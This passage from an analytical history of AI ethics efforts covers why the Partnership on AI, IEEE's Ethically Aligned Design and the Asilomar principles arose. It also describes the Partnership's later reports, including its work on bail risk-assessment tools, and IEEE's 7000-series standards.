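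| What the text stresses | Faults in current systems, such as bias and unexplained decisions | Trust, benefits and public education | Loss of control, superintelligence and races between developers |
| What it leaves out | Machines far beyond current ones | Bans, penalties and outside inspection | Perhaps the everyday faults of current products |

A finding supports one explanation only if it would be less likely under the other two. For example, none of the three texts provides for enforcement, but this omission might suggest a wish to avoid real constraints only in the case of the Partnership on AI, whose member companies could have made good conduct a condition of membership. IEEE's volunteers and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had no power to punish anyone, so their texts would have lacked penalties whatever their motives.

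### When the private work began

FLI's work is the easiest to place in time. Its Puerto Rico conference opened on 2 January 2015, so the organisers must have planned it in 2014. The decision to adopt principles at Asilomar may have come much later, possibly after AlphaGo's match in March 2016.

Newman dated IEEE's first discussions and ad hoc work to late 2015. In a personal history of the IEEE initiative, John Havens wrote that IEEE had invited him to speak about his book on AI and human values at SXSW, a festival in Austin, Texas. Eileen Lach of IEEE heard the talk and introduced Havens to Konstantinos Karachalios when Havens presented an early version of the idea that became Ethically Aligned Design. Lach and Karachalios were already planning something similar, and Karachalios calls Havens "the catalyst".

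Havens does not date the talk, but SXSW takes place in March, and March 2015 is more likely than March 2016, when the ad hoc work had already begun and the public launch was only weeks away. If the talk was in 2015, people at IEEE may have been thinking about the project about a year before the match. An article in Mashable on 3 October 2015 provides a firmer date. In it, Havens (2015) warned that without "values-based standards" for AI, its manufacturers' biases would define everyone's ethics. He also wanted people to stop "vilifying the AI community".

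eWeek linked the two seemingly conflicting dates for the Partnership's first talks to different stages. Research scientists at the five companies had been talking "over the past year or so", which means since about September 2015. Informal discussions about creating a nonprofit began "earlier this year", in 2016. By 1 September, Markoff reported, a memorandum was circulating among the companies with a tentative plan to announce the organisation in mid-September. The Partnership's own anniversary timeline starts with its founding in 2016 and omits the earlier talks.

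AlphaGo's match can't have set off the three initiatives, because each had roots in 2015 or earlier. If the researchers first discussed a nonprofit after March, the match may still have helped turn their conversations into an organisation. It may also have hastened IEEE's launch or made people keener to take part.

Attendance at the Future of Life Institute's conferences grew. The institute names 79 people in its group photograph from Puerto Rico, and about 150 attended Asilomar. Yann LeCun of Facebook, Andrew Ng of Baidu and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company attended Asilomar but are not in the photograph. AlphaGo may have helped attract them, but so may Elon Musk's research grants or two more years of progress in other parts of AI.

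The dates are less useful for choosing between the remaining explanations, because in 2015 AI products were spreading, newspapers were reporting more worries about AI, and the advocates had just held their first large conference, in Puerto Rico. The company researchers began their talks about eight months after that conference, as one would expect if the advocates had influenced them. But the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held its first international workshop on AI and ethics in January 2015, so researchers did not need FLI to introduce them to the subject.

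An article in Technology and Society that mentions this workshop attributes the greater prominence of AI ethics partly to public warnings by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. If that is right, the advocates caused some of the public worry, and the two explanations overlap. A company that did not share the fears Musk had helped to spread could still have joined the Partnership to calm them.

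### Who took part and who paid

The next table lists people with documented links to at least two of the initiatives. It draws mainly on IEEE's committee lists of December 2016 and the Future of Life Institute's lists of organisers and *Participants & Attendees* (2017). A dash means no documented role.

| Person | Partnership on AI | IEEE Global Initiative | FLI conferences and principles |
|---|---|---|---|
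| Francesca Rossi | Represented IBM; director | Executive committee; co-chaired the committee on building values into machines | Helped organise both conferences; scientific adviser to FLI |
| Eric Horvitz | Interim co-chair; director | Weapons committee | Helped organise both conferences |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Interim co-chair | – | Helped organise Puerto Rico; attended Asilomar |
| Demis Hassabis | No personal role; ran DeepMind, which took part with Google | – | Helped organise Puerto Rico; attended Asilomar |
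| Yann LeCun | Represented Facebook; director | – | Attended Asilomar |
| Dario Amodei, Tom Gruber, Subbarao Kambhampati | Directors from January 2017 | – | Attended Asilomar |
| Stuart Russell | – | Weapons committee | Helped organise both conferences |
| Bart Selman | – | Committee on general intelligence and superintelligence | Helped organise both conferences |
| Kay Firth-Butterfield | – | Vice-chair; co-chaired the committees on general principles and law | Attended Asilomar; gave FLI an interview about the principles |
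| John Havens | – | Executive director | Gave FLI an interview about the principles |
| Richard Mallah | – | Executive committee; chaired the weapons committee | FLI staff; helped organise Puerto Rico; attended Asilomar |
| Jaan Tallinn | – | Committee on building values into machines | Co-founder of FLI; helped fund and attended both conferences |

Only Rossi and Horvitz had roles in all three initiatives. The overlap between IEEE and FLI was wider than the table shows. At least 18 people on the committees that wrote the first draft of Ethically Aligned Design went to Asilomar a few weeks after IEEE published it. They included safety researchers such as Paul Christiano and Roman Yampolskiy, but also the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Matthew Scherer, and Peter Asaro and Heather Roff, who study autonomous weapons.

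This overlap gave members of the three groups many chances to exchange ideas, which helps to explain the similar wording in their texts. The overlap does not show who influenced whom, because conference organisers and committee chairs tend to invite the same prominent people. The lists would therefore overlap even if none of the groups had caused another to form.

Many of the links also came too late to explain a launch. Amodei, Gruber and Kambhampati attended Asilomar more than three months after the companies announced the Partnership. Conn's *John C. Havens Interview* (2017) appeared a year after IEEE launched the initiative that Havens ran as executive director.

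Horvitz seems to be the strongest link between FLI and the Partnership, but he may not have attended either FLI conference. FLI does not name him in the Puerto Rico photograph or in the list of Asilomar participants. He could have attended and missed the photograph, but he could also have helped to choose speakers without travelling. The claim that he and Suleyman conceived the Partnership in Puerto Rico needs evidence that he was there.

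Rossi's role in Puerto Rico is weak evidence about IBM, because FLI listed her as a professor at the University of Padova at the time. IBM, Amazon and Facebook therefore had no employees on the organising committee. FLI's network may explain how some of the Partnership's founders knew one another, but it does not easily explain why those three companies agreed to pay.

The three efforts differed more clearly in their funding than in their membership. Donors who supported AI safety work paid for most of the Asilomar conference. The technology companies funded the Partnership. IEEE ran its initiative through its standards arm and hired Havens as a consultant, while volunteers wrote the text.

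### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership is the hardest case and shows how the four points work together. Its dates fit the gradual spread of AI, growing public worry and the advocates' campaign.

The Partnership on AI began with talks among research scientists, which fits the explanation based on advances in AI. None of the companies' public representatives was a lawyer or lobbyist, which counts slightly against regulation as the original motive. But researchers can talk for years without funding, and they usually cannot commit several years of company money by themselves, so the main thing to explain is why their employers agreed to fund an organisation.

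Two other details are harder to interpret. Markoff reported that DeepMind had asked to participate separately from Google. Its founders had closer ties to the safety advocates than most people in the industry, and they may have wanted their own say in the Partnership or simply to preserve DeepMind's separate identity. Hager (2016) connected the Partnership with a roundtable of academics and companies that had called for a lasting way to talk to each other. That could help explain why the board included academics, but not why the companies promised to educate the public.

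The wording of the tenets best fits public worry as the explanation. The tenets put benefits first and public education second, and end with trust and openness among AI scientists. LeCun's statement at the launch was about "the trust people have in us" (Fortune, 2016). SiliconANGLE described calming public fears as one of the chief reasons for the group. If faults in existing products had been the main concern, the tenets would probably have mentioned bias instead of leaving fairness as a subject for study.

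The tenets also leave out superintelligence and races between developers, which counts against a large role for the advocates. The lack of enforcement is consistent with companies wanting to reassure the public while committing to little, but competitors might also have refused to join a body that could punish them. The companies also gave outsiders half the votes, which suggests they wanted more than publicity.

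In the best account, the spread of AI products led researchers to start talking, and concern about public trust then helped persuade their companies to pay for an organisation and publish commitments. There is roughly a two-in-three chance that public worry was the main reason the companies acted. Fear of regulation probably contributed but is less likely to have been decisive. There is perhaps a one-in-ten chance that the Partnership would not have existed without the safety advocates.

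### The IEEE Global Initiative

IEEE's text fits the explanation based on advances in AI better than the Partnership's does, because most of it concerns practical problems with existing or foreseeable systems. Havens recalled that the chapter on design methods was the first to be drafted. It drew on value-sensitive design, in which engineers find out what matters to the people a system will affect before they build it. A 2015 book by Sarah Spiekermann, an information systems professor in Vienna, also influenced the chapter. She and Havens submitted the proposal for P7000, the initiative's first standards project. The work on methods did not depend on predictions about superintelligence.

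IEEE also had professional reasons that none of the three explanations fully covers. By 2016 its Society on Social Implications of Technology had been dealing with ethics and new technologies for 44 years. In IEEE Standards University's *Ethically Aligned Standards* (2017), the editor, Yatin Trivedi, introduced the subject with examples of engineering misconduct that do not require AI, such as falsified emissions reports. Havens wrote in the same issue that many engineers associated the word "ethics" with compliance and whistle-blowing. The initiative's members therefore often told them that "ethics is the new green", hoping companies would see ethics as a source of innovation, as many had come to see environmental protection.

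Public fear also mattered, since IEEE gave it as a reason for the launch. At the meeting in The Hague in August 2016, Rossi suggested that the draft chapters call each problem an "issue" instead of a "concern", because "concern" might sound negative. The committees made the change. This shows some care about how the document would sound, but it happened months after the initiative began, so it is little evidence of why IEEE started it.

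The best evidence for the advocates' influence comes from Havens, who credited FLI with developing the first ethical code of its kind for AI at the Puerto Rico conference. He was referring to the open letter on research priorities, although it was mainly a call for research. FLI's example may well have encouraged him. But Lach and Karachalios were planning their own project before he presented his idea, and he did not attribute their plans to FLI.

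IEEE most likely started the initiative because the spread of AI gave it a new reason to pursue a long-standing professional interest, with public fear as a secondary cause. Confidence in this explanation should be around 70%. The advocates almost certainly shaped the chapter on superintelligence, but there is probably less than a 10% chance that they were the main cause of the initiative.

### The Asilomar principles

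Safety advocates were very likely (about 95%) the main cause of the Asilomar principles, judging by who was involved and who provided the money.

The text of the Asilomar principles fits the verdict less well, because only five of the 23 concern AI far more powerful than existing systems. This is only weak evidence against the verdict, since FLI drew on earlier reports with wider concerns and the 90% threshold favoured principles that sceptics of superintelligence could accept. A broad list also suited advocates who wanted mainstream researchers to take them seriously.

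The other explanations help show why people from industry attended. In its programme for Puerto Rico, FLI had asked how legislation could best "protect the AI industry and consumers". It gave the example of self-driving cars that halved the 32,000 annual deaths on US roads, and wrote that the manufacturers would receive 16,000 lawsuits rather than thank-you notes. Kent Walker, Google's general counsel, sat on that session's panel and later attended Asilomar. Companies therefore had a commercial reason to follow the discussion, whatever they thought about superintelligence. Progress in AI probably also made researchers more willing to listen to the advocates.

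### Records that could settle what remains

The memorandum that the five companies circulated in 2016 would be the most useful document for explaining the Partnership, especially alongside early drafts of the tenets and the internal funding requests. If executives approved the funding because they expected new laws, the explanation based on regulation would become much stronger. If the requests mentioned loss of control and lawyers later removed it from the tenets, the advocates' influence would look larger than the published text suggests. The date of the first proposal for a nonprofit would show whether AlphaGo's match could have affected the decision to create one.

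For IEEE, the key records are the internal proposal for the initiative and any messages between Lach and Karachalios from 2015. IEEE's public page on how the activity began states its mission but not its starting date. If the proposal cited FLI's open letter as its model, that would suggest the advocates played a larger role. If it cited demand from engineers or companies, that would support the professional explanation.

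FLI's original list of draft principles and its survey results could show why the final text contains so little about superintelligence. FLI may have proposed more principles on the subject that participants rejected, or it may have chosen a broad list from the start.

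## What the Partnership on AI has produced

The Partnership on AI had no executive director for its first year. Terah Lyons, who had advised the US government's chief technology officer on AI policy, took the job in October 2017. The organisation published its first research report in April 2019, two and a half years after the companies announced the partnership.

### Members

In May 2017, 22 organisations joined the founding companies. TechRepublic (2017) listed eight businesses among them, including Intel, eBay, Salesforce and Sony. The others included research institutes and nonprofits concerned with privacy and human rights, according to Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*. Membership passed 80 by April 2019, when more than half the members were nonprofits, and 100 by the end of that year. In July 2026 the Partnership had more than 150 partners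 in over 20 countries, according to its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026).

Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined on 16 October 2018 as the first member from China. Lyons said at the time that any conversation about the future of AI was incomplete without China. Baidu left in 2020. IndiaAI linked the departure to growing tension between China and the United States, but Baidu blamed its finances and said it was discussing a renewal. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists roughly 140 partners, including Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, but not Baidu.

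Access Now resigned in 2020. VentureBeat named Nvidia, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation as members in 2019, but they are also missing from the 2025 list. They may have resigned or not renewed their memberships. Anthropic is missing too, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sat on the Partnership's first board. All six founding companies remain, including Facebook, now called Meta. OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute have joined them.

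### Money

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Partnership's annual US tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
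| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The Partnership spent about $52 million in these eight years. In 2017 and 2018 it received far more than it could use, because it had few staff. For the next five years it spent more than it received, and its net assets fell by more than half. This decline was probably less serious than it looks, because a charity that gets several years of funding at the start will normally run deficits later. But the reserve could not have covered such deficits for much longer, and the 2024 surplus came after income had risen by 40% in a year.

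Salaries and executive compensation came to $5.3 million in 2024, nearly two-thirds of the Partnership's spending. Lyons left in January 2021. Rebecca Finlay, a board member, took over temporarily and became chief executive in October 2021.

The Partnership on AI depends less on companies than in its early years, but it reports that they still provided 53% of its income in 2025, with philanthropy providing the other 47%. Companies cannot earmark their main contributions, but they can make separate gifts for research they choose. DeepMind, for example, paid for a 2020 fellowship to study why the AI industry struggled to hire and keep women and people of colour, an uncomfortable subject for technology companies.

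### How it makes a publication

The Partnership's first three working groups covered labour and the economy; safety-critical AI; and fairness, transparency and accountability. Their members came from partner organisations, and the Partnership's staff ran the projects. The *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) says the Partnership chose projects for their timeliness, their likely impact and what its partners could add. Steering committees on subjects such as media, policy and business use of AI now do similar work.

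A publication usually starts with discussions in one of these groups. Staff write a draft, often with help from partners, and circulate it for comments. The Partnership then publishes the text under its own name. Partners do not take a binding vote on it. In the Partnership's words, they "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate".

The Partnership on AI's 2019 *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* followed this procedure. Between 30 and 40 partners suggested changes or wrote parts of it, but it includes a warning against reading it as the view of any particular member. The staff presented it as an attempt to describe what AI researchers widely believed.

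This method lets the Partnership publish criticism that some members dislike, because no single company can veto it. It also lets a member company help write the Partnership's advice and then ignore it. In 2025 the Partnership added a standing council of outside researchers to advise on the independence and rigour of its work. The council may improve the Partnership's advice, but it does not make members follow it.

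### California's bail law

The Partnership's best-documented internal dispute concerned Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), which California passed in 2018. The law would have abolished cash bail, under which arrested people pay to go free until their trial. According to EFF, the digital-rights group, each county would instead have had to use a risk-assessment tool to classify everyone arrested as a low, medium or high risk of missing court or committing another crime before trial. Such a tool is a statistical model that turns facts about a person, such as age and criminal record, into a score.

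The state's Judicial Council had to write rules on how courts should use the scores, and invited comments. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to help with a joint statement, writing, "we believe there is room to impact this legislation".

Ochigame, then at the MIT Media Lab, described the draft in The Intercept. The staff had set out minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly, covering data quality, bias in the predictions, what exactly a tool should predict, user training, transparency, record-keeping and evaluation after a court had started using a tool.

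Ochigame and three colleagues objected in December. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, and they did not believe technical changes could make the tools fair. One colleague wrote that the draft made the tools look legitimate by treating the problem as a technical one that "better data sets" could solve. Another feared that this was the risk the group had been warning against. A coalition of campaigners against jail expansion, including Black Lives Matter, argued that no tool could correct for bias when police had treated racial groups differently.

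The researchers urged Joichi Ito, the lab's director, to leave the Partnership. They also proposed a rival alliance of universities and nonprofits, and suggested giving the lab's contribution to groups that did more substantial work on criminal justice. Ito agreed with part of the criticism. He told a hedge-fund manager that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say" against unreliable algorithms. But the lab stayed and was still a partner in 2025.

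In the final version, the staff added that many experts believed a court could never justly detain someone based on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession" and argued that it did not hurt the big companies, because none of them sold tools for bail decisions.

### What the Partnership recommended

The work on S.B. 10 grew into the national report that the Partnership published on 26 April 2019. It contains ten requirements for any jurisdiction that uses the tools. Three concern the data and the predictions, three the people who use the scores, and four public oversight.

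The first requirement is that the data measure what the tool is supposed to predict. Arrest records, as Horvitz had told the Senate, partly reflect how the police work. They may be a fair guide to bank robbery, because people report nearly every case. But police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession much more often than white Americans, although both groups use the drug at similar rates, so arrest records are a poor guide to that offense.

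The second requirement, to measure and reduce bias, raises a mathematical problem. Suppose a tool rates people as high or low risk, and police later rearrest 60% of those rated high risk and 20% of those rated low risk, whatever their race. The scores are then equally reliable for everyone, which statisticians call calibration within groups. Suppose also that the tool rates 75 of 100 Black defendants as high risk, but only 25 of 100 white defendants.

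Among Black defendants, 30 of the 75 with a high rating and 20 with a low rating are not rearrested. The tool has therefore wrongly given a high rating to 30 of the 50 who are not rearrested, or 60%. Among white defendants, 10 of the 25 with a high rating and 60 with a low rating are not rearrested, so the error rate is 10 of 70, or 14%. A developer could make these error rates equal, but then a high score would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. The Partnership's staff therefore wrote that choosing a method is a question of law, policy and ethics as well as statistics. They suggested comparing several methods and avoiding any tool that did very badly on either measure.

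Other requirements concern how judges read the scores. In a study that the staff cited, only 35% of defendants in the highest of five risk categories missed court or were arrested again before trial. A judge might assume that the top fifth of the scale meant a risk of 80% or more. The Partnership wanted tools to show how uncertain each prediction was, and to give separate scores for missing court and committing a crime, because the two risks call for different responses. A defendant with no transport, for example, may need a lift to court rather than detention.

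Under the oversight requirements, public authorities should make the policy choices, researchers should be able to examine the data and software, defendants should be able to challenge their scores, and independent reviewers should keep checking the tools. Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, told VentureBeat that no available tool met all ten requirements.

### The case for the Partnership's position

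Ochigame's account makes the Partnership's position sound weaker than it was in the published report. The staff wrote that courts should not detain anyone on the basis of the tools alone, and that one option was to stop using them in detention decisions until developers had solved the problems. They recorded that some members thought no improvement would be enough. They also warned that governments might set standards that were easy to meet.

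The staff also addressed the usual defence of the tools, that judges are biased too. They agreed that comparing a tool with current practice could be useful, especially where the law already required a tool. But they reported wide agreement among the people they consulted that governments should compare the tool with other possible reforms. A tool might be fairer than cash bail, for instance, and still be worse than a prompt hearing with a lawyer.

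California had also passed the law before the staff began writing, so someone who opposed risk assessment could still reasonably want the courts to use it with better data and more safeguards. Ochigame argued that the founding companies had little to lose by conceding because they had no bail tools to sell. If so, they also had no profits from such tools to protect, which makes it harder to explain the original draft as a defence of their products.

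The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer, because a developer could endorse the Partnership's minimum requirements and carry on with a tool that fell short of them. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that had developed a widely used risk assessment tool, welcomed the Partnership's report four days after it was published. Its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) agreed with the list of principles and described the organisation's own tool as part of the solution. Arnold Ventures had met some of the requirements by publishing the tool's formula and paying for research, but the tool still fell short of the minimum.

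Some groups asked for more. Writing for a coalition of civil-rights and research organisations, Koepke argued in *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* that the proposed rules needed major changes to be constitutionally defensible. The Daily Journal reported that in July 2019, 27 academics from universities including MIT and Harvard wrote to the council and the law's sponsors to warn them about the tools' flaws. Membership in the Partnership had not stopped other groups from taking a firmer position in public, and the Partnership's staff cited the coalition's comments in their own report.

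S.B. 10 never took effect because Californians voted it down in November 2020, in a referendum the bail-bond industry paid for. A separate state law, set out in LegiScan's *California 2019 SB36 Chaptered* (2019), required agencies to check at least every three years that their tools were valid. This resembles the Partnership's tenth requirement, but other groups were asking for similar checks, so it is weak evidence that the Partnership influenced the law. The Partnership does not mention the report in its anniversary timeline.

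In 2020 the Partnership took a firmer position by opposing the use of a system outright. The federal Bureau of Prisons was using a risk tool called PATTERN to help decide which prisoners could serve their sentences at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Partnership published a paper whose title included the words "Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used", though its target was a government agency rather than a member selling a product.

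### The AI Incident Database

The Partnership launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020 to help developers avoid repeating past mistakes. People submit published accounts of harm or near-harm from AI, and editors group accounts of the same event together. A company planning a chatbot can look up how Microsoft's went wrong on Twitter in 2016. Aviation has kept similar records for decades. A separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, later took over the database.

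The Partnership's members do not have to report their own failures to the database, so it depends heavily on what journalists find. The Partnership on AI counts more than 1,000 reports, but several may describe one event, and a rise in reports could come from more failures, more use of AI or more press attention. The database is useful for learning how systems fail, but it can't show how often, because nobody knows how many times people used the same systems without trouble.

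### Publishing risky research

AI researchers normally publish their methods so that others can check and build on them, but the same details can help someone produce propaganda or break into computers. OpenAI started an argument about this in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 and at first held back the full version for fear of misuse.

The Partnership published its guidance on the problem in 2021. It asked researchers to describe possible harms in their papers, and research leaders to consider those harms early in a project and praise staff who pointed them out. It asked conferences and journals to make such discussion part of peer review and to create a separate process for papers that raised serious concerns. The Partnership did not list subjects that researchers should keep secret, which made the guidance easier to accept but left the hardest decisions to the people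 who wanted to publish.

Meta cited the guidance in 2022 when it released OPT-175B, a large language model. Meta gave researchers access to the full model on request and published notes on how its engineers had trained it. This was consistent with the guidance, but Meta might have released the model the same way without it.

Google DeepMind adopted another set of recommendations that year, which is clearer evidence of use. These concerned data enrichment, the work of labeling images, rating answers or otherwise preparing data for AI systems, often done for low pay through outside contractors. They cover matters such as pay and clear instructions, which a company can write into its contracts. A manager can check whether a contractor has paid the agreed rate much more easily than whether a researcher has thought hard enough about misuse.

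### Synthetic media

In 2019 the Partnership began working on synthetic media, images, sound and video that AI has made or altered. With the BBC and WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video, it set up a committee and advised on a competition to build software that detects fake videos. The Partnership also says that conversations among its members that year inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a technical standard for attaching a record of origin to a photograph or video. If so, one of the Partnership's most practical effects came from bringing people together rather than from its publications.

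In February 2023 the Partnership launched a framework for media made or changed by AI, with ten founding supporters, including Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok. The framework has separate advice for those who build the tools, create media with them and distribute the results. All three groups should be open about what a system can do, seek consent from people depicted in the media, and tell audiences when AI has made or changed something. They can disclose AI use with a visible label or a hidden signal that software can read. The framework also lists harmful uses, such as impersonating someone to commit fraud.

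Besides signing, each supporter agreed to write a case study showing how it had applied the framework to a real problem. In 2024 the Partnership published case studies from 16 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google, the fact-checking technology group Meedan and Code for Africa provided the last round, and the Partnership's staff then drew lessons from the case studies of 18 supporters.

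These studies are the best record of how members used any of the Partnership's advice. They describe what each organisation considered and why it chose a particular label. But each organisation picked its own case and wrote its own account, and the Partnership did not inspect the organisations' other products. A company could therefore describe a careful decision and leave out careless ones.

### Foundation models and agents

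In October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Partnership published guidance on how companies should release foundation models. These are large, general-purpose AI systems that other products can build on, such as the language models behind chatbots. The advice depends on how capable a model is and how the company makes it available. A company can watch for misuse of a model it runs on its own computers and withdraw it, but it cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

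The Partnership therefore asked for more testing and caution with more capable models, and advised companies to start with staged or restricted access to the most advanced ones before considering an open release. It also recommended reporting serious incidents and documenting a model's limits. This guidance was far more specific than the 2016 tenets. A company could follow it step by step, although it still had to judge for itself which category its model belonged to.

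There is less evidence that companies adopted this guidance than there is for the synthetic media guidance. The Partnership's anniversary timeline names companies that used its advice on data workers, research publication and synthetic media, but none that adopted this guidance. In 2025 the Partnership followed up with a study of how model providers document the effects of their models after release, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology cited the study.

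The Partnership also contributed to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they are meeting duties under the EU's binding AI Act. The European Commission and the board of national representatives that oversees the Act approved the code in 2025. Many organisations took part in the drafting, so we cannot tell from the Partnership's participation how much of the text it changed. Contributing to the code was still a change in the Partnership's work. Its founders had promised in 2016 not to lobby, and it dates its own entry into "the policy sphere" to 2023.

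Three publications in 2025 dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or changing software with little supervision. One covered detecting failures while an agent is still working. This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may already have acted on its mistake, for example by sending a payment. The other two covered how governments should prepare for agents and how rules might work across borders.

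### The Progress Hub

In 2026 the Partnership adopted a strategic plan for 2027 to 2031. Its main theme is trust among all the organisations involved in making and using AI, with particular attention to human relationships, well-being and sharing the economic gains. In October the Partnership started a programme on AI and psychological well-being and announced eight new partners for it.

On 6 July 2026, during the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the Partnership announced the Global AI Progress Hub, a website where organisations will list what they are doing to make AI responsible, their progress and the results. The Partnership will also publish a yearly report on whether these actions have had real effects. A working group of partners and outsiders will guide the method.

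Finlay explained the need for it in a press release from the Partnership on AI: "The responsible AI field does not lack principles." She said the field lacked proof. Her criticism also applies to the Partnership, which has had published tenets since 2016 but has not published a regular check on whether members follow them.

How useful the hub is will depend on what organisations must disclose. If they choose their own entries, as supporters of the synthetic-media framework chose their own cases, a company will have little reason to list a safeguard that failed. The yearly report could correct for this if its writers can ask for evidence and name the companies that refuse to provide it. BBC StoryWorks and the think tank New America were among the first contributors, and the Partnership plans to open the hub to the public in spring 2027.

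## What the IEEE initiative produced, from guidelines to standards

IEEE's initiative had an advantage over the Partnership on AI because it belonged to a standards body, so its members could propose turning their advice into standards. IEEE had published at least eleven documents in the resulting 7000 series by late 2026, but there is much less evidence that companies use them.

### Three versions of Ethically Aligned Design

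IEEE received over 200 pages of comments on the first draft. It had planned to address them all directly, but admitted a year later that the response had overwhelmed its volunteers. Many readers thought the draft was too Western, and many wanted the committees to agree on what key terms meant. IEEE recruited members from countries including China, Japan, Brazil, Russia, Iran and Thailand, created a committee on classical ethics, and began a shared glossary.

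The second draft, from December 2017, added five chapters, on classical ethics, well-being, policy, mixed reality and affective computing (machines that recognise or imitate emotions). Readers sent over 300 pages of comments, which IEEE published unedited in *EADv2 Feedback*.

By the First Edition of March 2019, IEEE counted more than a thousand participants, up from about 100 for the first draft. Havens estimated that over 400 members had written text and about 1,000 others had edited it or commented. IEEE dropped the word "candidate" from the recommendations after reviewers checked each chapter's maturity and its consistency with the other chapters and with IEEE policy. They also considered whether IEEE needed to stay neutral on subjects where it might later be active, which could help explain why the chapters on weapons and superintelligence were delayed.

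The First Edition added three general principles to the five in the second draft: people's control over their data, evidence that a system works for its purpose, and competence among its operators. The comments clearly affected who took part and the wording, but particular recommendations are harder to trace to particular comments.

### How a recommendation becomes a standard

The Standards Association's Board of Governors endorsed the First Edition, but only as guidance. A standard has to go through a separate procedure:

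1. Someone proposes a project, and one of IEEE's technical societies sponsors it. The Computer Society, for example, sponsored the project on algorithmic bias.
2. The Standards Board approves a project authorisation request, which fixes the title and scope. The project gets a number beginning with P.
3. A working group of volunteers writes a draft.
4. A separate group votes on it. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. The working group has to respond to objections and may revise the draft for another vote.
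5. The Standards Board checks that everyone followed the procedure and approves the text. IEEE then publishes it without the P.

Developing a standard takes years. According to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), IEEE authorised the transparency project in 2016 and the project on fail-safe design in 2017. It approved the transparency standard in 2021 and the fail-safe design standard in 2024.

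The table of published documents combines IEEE's portfolio of AI standards with *PARs Under Development*, a July 2026 list from one of IEEE's societies.

| Number and year | Subject |
|---|---|
| 7000-2021 | Addressing ethical concerns during system design |
| 7001-2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems |
| 7002-2022 | Data privacy process |
| 7003-2024 | Algorithmic bias |
| 7005-2021 | Employers' handling of staff data |
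| 7007-2021 | Shared definitions for ethical robotics |
| 7009-2024 | Fail-safe design |
| 7010-2020 | Effects on human well-being (a recommended practice) |
| 7012-2025 | Privacy terms that machines can read |
| 7014-2024 | Machines that imitate empathy |
| 7014.1-2026 | Imitated empathy in general-purpose AI "partners" (a recommended practice) |

Nine of these come from the 14 projects that IEEE listed in 2019. Of the other five, P7011, on rating the trustworthiness of news sources, was still unfinished in July 2026 and had only an acting chair. IEEE's portfolio, which dates from late 2024 or soon after, still listed two more as projects: P7004, on children's and students' data, and P7008, on machines that nudge people's behaviour.

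That portfolio omits the last two, P7006 and P7013, without explanation. P7013 concerned automated facial analysis, and P7006 concerned a personal AI agent that would manage its owner's data on terms the owner had set. Part of the idea behind P7006 remains in 7012, which lets a person state privacy terms that a company's software can read and accept.

### IEEE 7000: from values to system requirements

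IEEE 7000 gives engineering teams a procedure for identifying which values a product affects and designing for them. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains the steps. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard and Till Winkler was a member, so they know it well but are not neutral judges of it.

One of their examples is a clothes shop that wants to track older customers indoors so that staff can find and help them. The steps might go as follows, with invented figures for the targets:

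1. **Collect values.** The team describes the app to customers, staff and critics. It asks what good and harm the app would do if many people used it, how it would affect people's characters in the long run, and which of the team's own moral rules are at stake. In a culture with a different ethical tradition, the team can add a question from that tradition.
2. **Group them.** Customers who want quick service and customers who get lost in the shop both care about helpfulness. Someone who doesn't want the shop to sell a record of her movements cares about privacy. The team then consults the law and the philosophical literature for aspects that nobody mentioned.
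3. **Rank them.** Executives and representatives of the people affected put the core values in order. The customers may prefer helpfulness, but the criteria for ranking include existing ethical guidelines and not using people merely as a means. The team also checks the order against the law, so privacy has to rank high enough for the app to comply.
4. **Write requirements.** For privacy, nine out of ten customers over 70 must be able to explain what the app records after reading the consent screen once. For helpfulness, an assistant must arrive within two minutes of a call.
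5. **Find threats and controls.** Legal jargon threatens the first requirement, so the designers add a short summary in plain words. A shortage of staff threatens the second. Software cannot fix that, so the shop has to hire more people.
6. **Keep a record.** The team enters each value, requirement, threat and control in a "Value Register". After the launch, it checks whether customers get the expected benefits and repeats the analysis if they do not.

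For riskier products, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and documents the risk that remains.

Spiekermann and Winkler think that starting from a ready-made list of principles can mislead a team. One group of students at their university, who had read such a list, named privacy as the shop's main ethical challenge. Another group, who had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to older customers, chose helpfulness. It is unclear whether the list or the visit made the difference. Customers may also worry less about privacy because they do not know what a company can do with their data, which is one reason to keep a list at hand.

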